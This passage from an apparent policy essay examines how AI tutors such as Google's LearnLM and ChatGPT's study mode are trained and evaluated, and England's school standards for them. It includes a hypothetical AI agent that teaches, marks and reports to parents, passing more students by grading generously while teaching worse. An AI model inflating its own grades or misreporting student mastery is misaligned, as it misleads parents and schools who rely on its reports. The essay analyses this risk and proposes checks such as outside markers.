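**Letting teachers overrule the tutor.** In one trial, 17 human tutors checked every message from Google's LearnLM before a student saw it, and approved over 76% with at most a character or two changed. That approval rate is reassuring, but a school saves little staff time if someone must read every message. Teachers can also be wrong, as when they moved Cognitive Tutor students out of unfinished sections. Their corrections are still a valuable record of where the tutor goes wrong, but training the tutor to minimise them would reward whatever a busy teacher is least likely to question.

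### What Google and OpenAI aim for

Google has mostly avoided defining good teaching when training its AI tutor. *LearnLM* (2024) calls a tutor's ideal behaviour "prohibitively difficult to define" because it varies with age, subject, culture and educational philosophy. Google instead trained the model to follow teaching instructions from a teacher or software developer, such as "do not reveal the answer", even when a student tries to get around them. People rated replies by how well they followed the instructions. Google trained a reward model on those ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the tutor to score highly on it. Google found this significantly more effective than training on example conversations alone.

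Rewarding a tutor for following instructions is sensible where schools want different things, and it lets a teacher allow worked examples for beginners. But it leaves the hardest decision to whoever writes the instructions, so a tutor that follows a bad lesson plan would get a high reward.

Google's *Evidence Based LearnLM* (2025) lists five general principles for evaluating AI tutors: inspiring active learning, managing cognitive load (how much a student has to keep in mind at once), deepening metacognition (students' awareness of their own thinking), stimulating curiosity, and adapting to the learner. In the 2024 evaluation, experienced tutors played the part of students in 49 scenarios. Other experts compared the resulting conversations and preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Gemini model it was based on. No students took part, so the evaluation measured what experts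 consider good tutoring.

The Sierra Leone trial later supplied the missing kind of evidence. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, also reports that the share of questions in which students sought solutions fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. Google plans further randomised trials in other countries. Developers can use expert preferences to guide their work from week to week and occasional trials to check the result. This is close to keeping a separate measure out of training. However, the trial tested the tutor together with teachers who planned the lessons, so it can't confirm that the experts' preferences identify the better tutor.

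OpenAI also began with instructions, which it wrote with teachers and researchers so that ChatGPT's study mode would guide students step by step. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* sets out a plan to train this behaviour into the main models after learning what works "through iteration and student feedback". Student feedback is a risky basis for deciding what works, since the students in Turkey couldn't tell which tutor had helped them.

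OpenAI also ran a randomised study, reported in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams with either study mode or ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube. Study mode raised microeconomics scores by about 15% but made no clear difference in neuroscience, where some students had technical problems. Because no group used ordinary ChatGPT, the study can't show that the gain came from study mode's step-by-step teaching, though OpenAI takes the results as support for that style. Students might have gained as much from a chatbot that just explained things.

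OpenAI now says there is "no silver bullet in terms of what to optimize for", and wants schools and education systems to choose between competing goals. Stanford SCALE's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* quotes the company describing existing research as "early and mixed" and warning that some questions may take years to answer.

### One agent that teaches, grades and reports

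Proxies become harder to check when the same system teaches and produces the evidence of what students learned. Suppose a school has one AI agent teach fractions, mark the work and write to parents. If the agent explains a method wrongly, it may also mark the wrong method as correct and report that the student has mastered fractions. Because the lesson, the mark and the report are consistent, nobody has a reason to check for a mistake.

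Selecting between versions of the agent makes this worse. For example, 70 students in 100 might be able to do the work unaided when the agent passes 85. A new version might teach less well, so that only 65 can do it, but mark more generously and pass 90. A developer who compares pass rates will release the new version. This can happen without the agent deceiving anyone. Campbell's law describes the same pressure on schools, but a school usually can't rewrite an outside exam, and this agent sets the standard every time it marks.

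OpenAI is building a system with some of these features. Its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite includes the instructions that shape the tutor, software that picks out moments of learning in conversations, and graders that score those moments. Other graders assess qualities such as persistence in the same student over time. OpenAI intends to use the results to improve its models and to inform schools.

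Durham University's blog post *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure to show that its own product works. The conflict of interest is real, but existing tests miss things like persistence, and OpenAI is not working entirely alone. Its suite of measures includes established tests from other organisations, and the University of Tartu and Stanford are helping to study it with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. The suite can also include exam scores "where available". Those scores should be compulsory wherever OpenAI uses the suite's graders to train a tutor, because a grader that predicted exam results before the training may not predict them afterwards.

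Schools can guard against inflated pass rates fairly cheaply by having outside markers grade a random sample of unaided work. If the agent passes 85% of students and outside markers would pass only 70%, a sample of 100 scripts would usually reveal the difference, because its margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Reports to parents could also include a piece of the student's unaided work, which a teacher can check in a minute or two.

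### England's rules for schools

Governments have started to specify tutors' behaviour directly. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out the standards that AI products should meet for use in English schools and colleges. For products that students use, the department expects developers to:

- start with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt;
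- track and report *cognitive offloading*, meaning requests for the system to do the student's thinking;
- set time limits that students can't bypass, which teachers can override if they record a reason;
- avoid designing conversations to prolong use for engagement or revenue;
- publish a plan for the product's effect on child development, with outcome measures and dates for review.

Most of these standards are rules about conduct, the kind of restriction Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when results are hard to measure. An inspector can check them without waiting for an exam. They also address two proxies, since a company can't meet them by handing out answers or keeping children online.

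The rules create new proxies, though. A student can fake an attempt by typing a random number. The Department for Education also counts clicking a button to reveal a worked example as offloading. If schools choose products by their offloading figures, developers will have a reason to make worked examples harder to reach, even for beginners who need them. The standards allow exceptions, but their only example is reviewing earlier material.

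The requirement to publish outcome measures comes closest to specifying learning itself. But it lets the developer choose the measure, which could be a delayed test without AI or a satisfaction survey. The department also expects robust and transparent evidence for any claims suppliers make. A school comparing two tutors could start by asking each company for results from an unaided test that the company didn't use in training.
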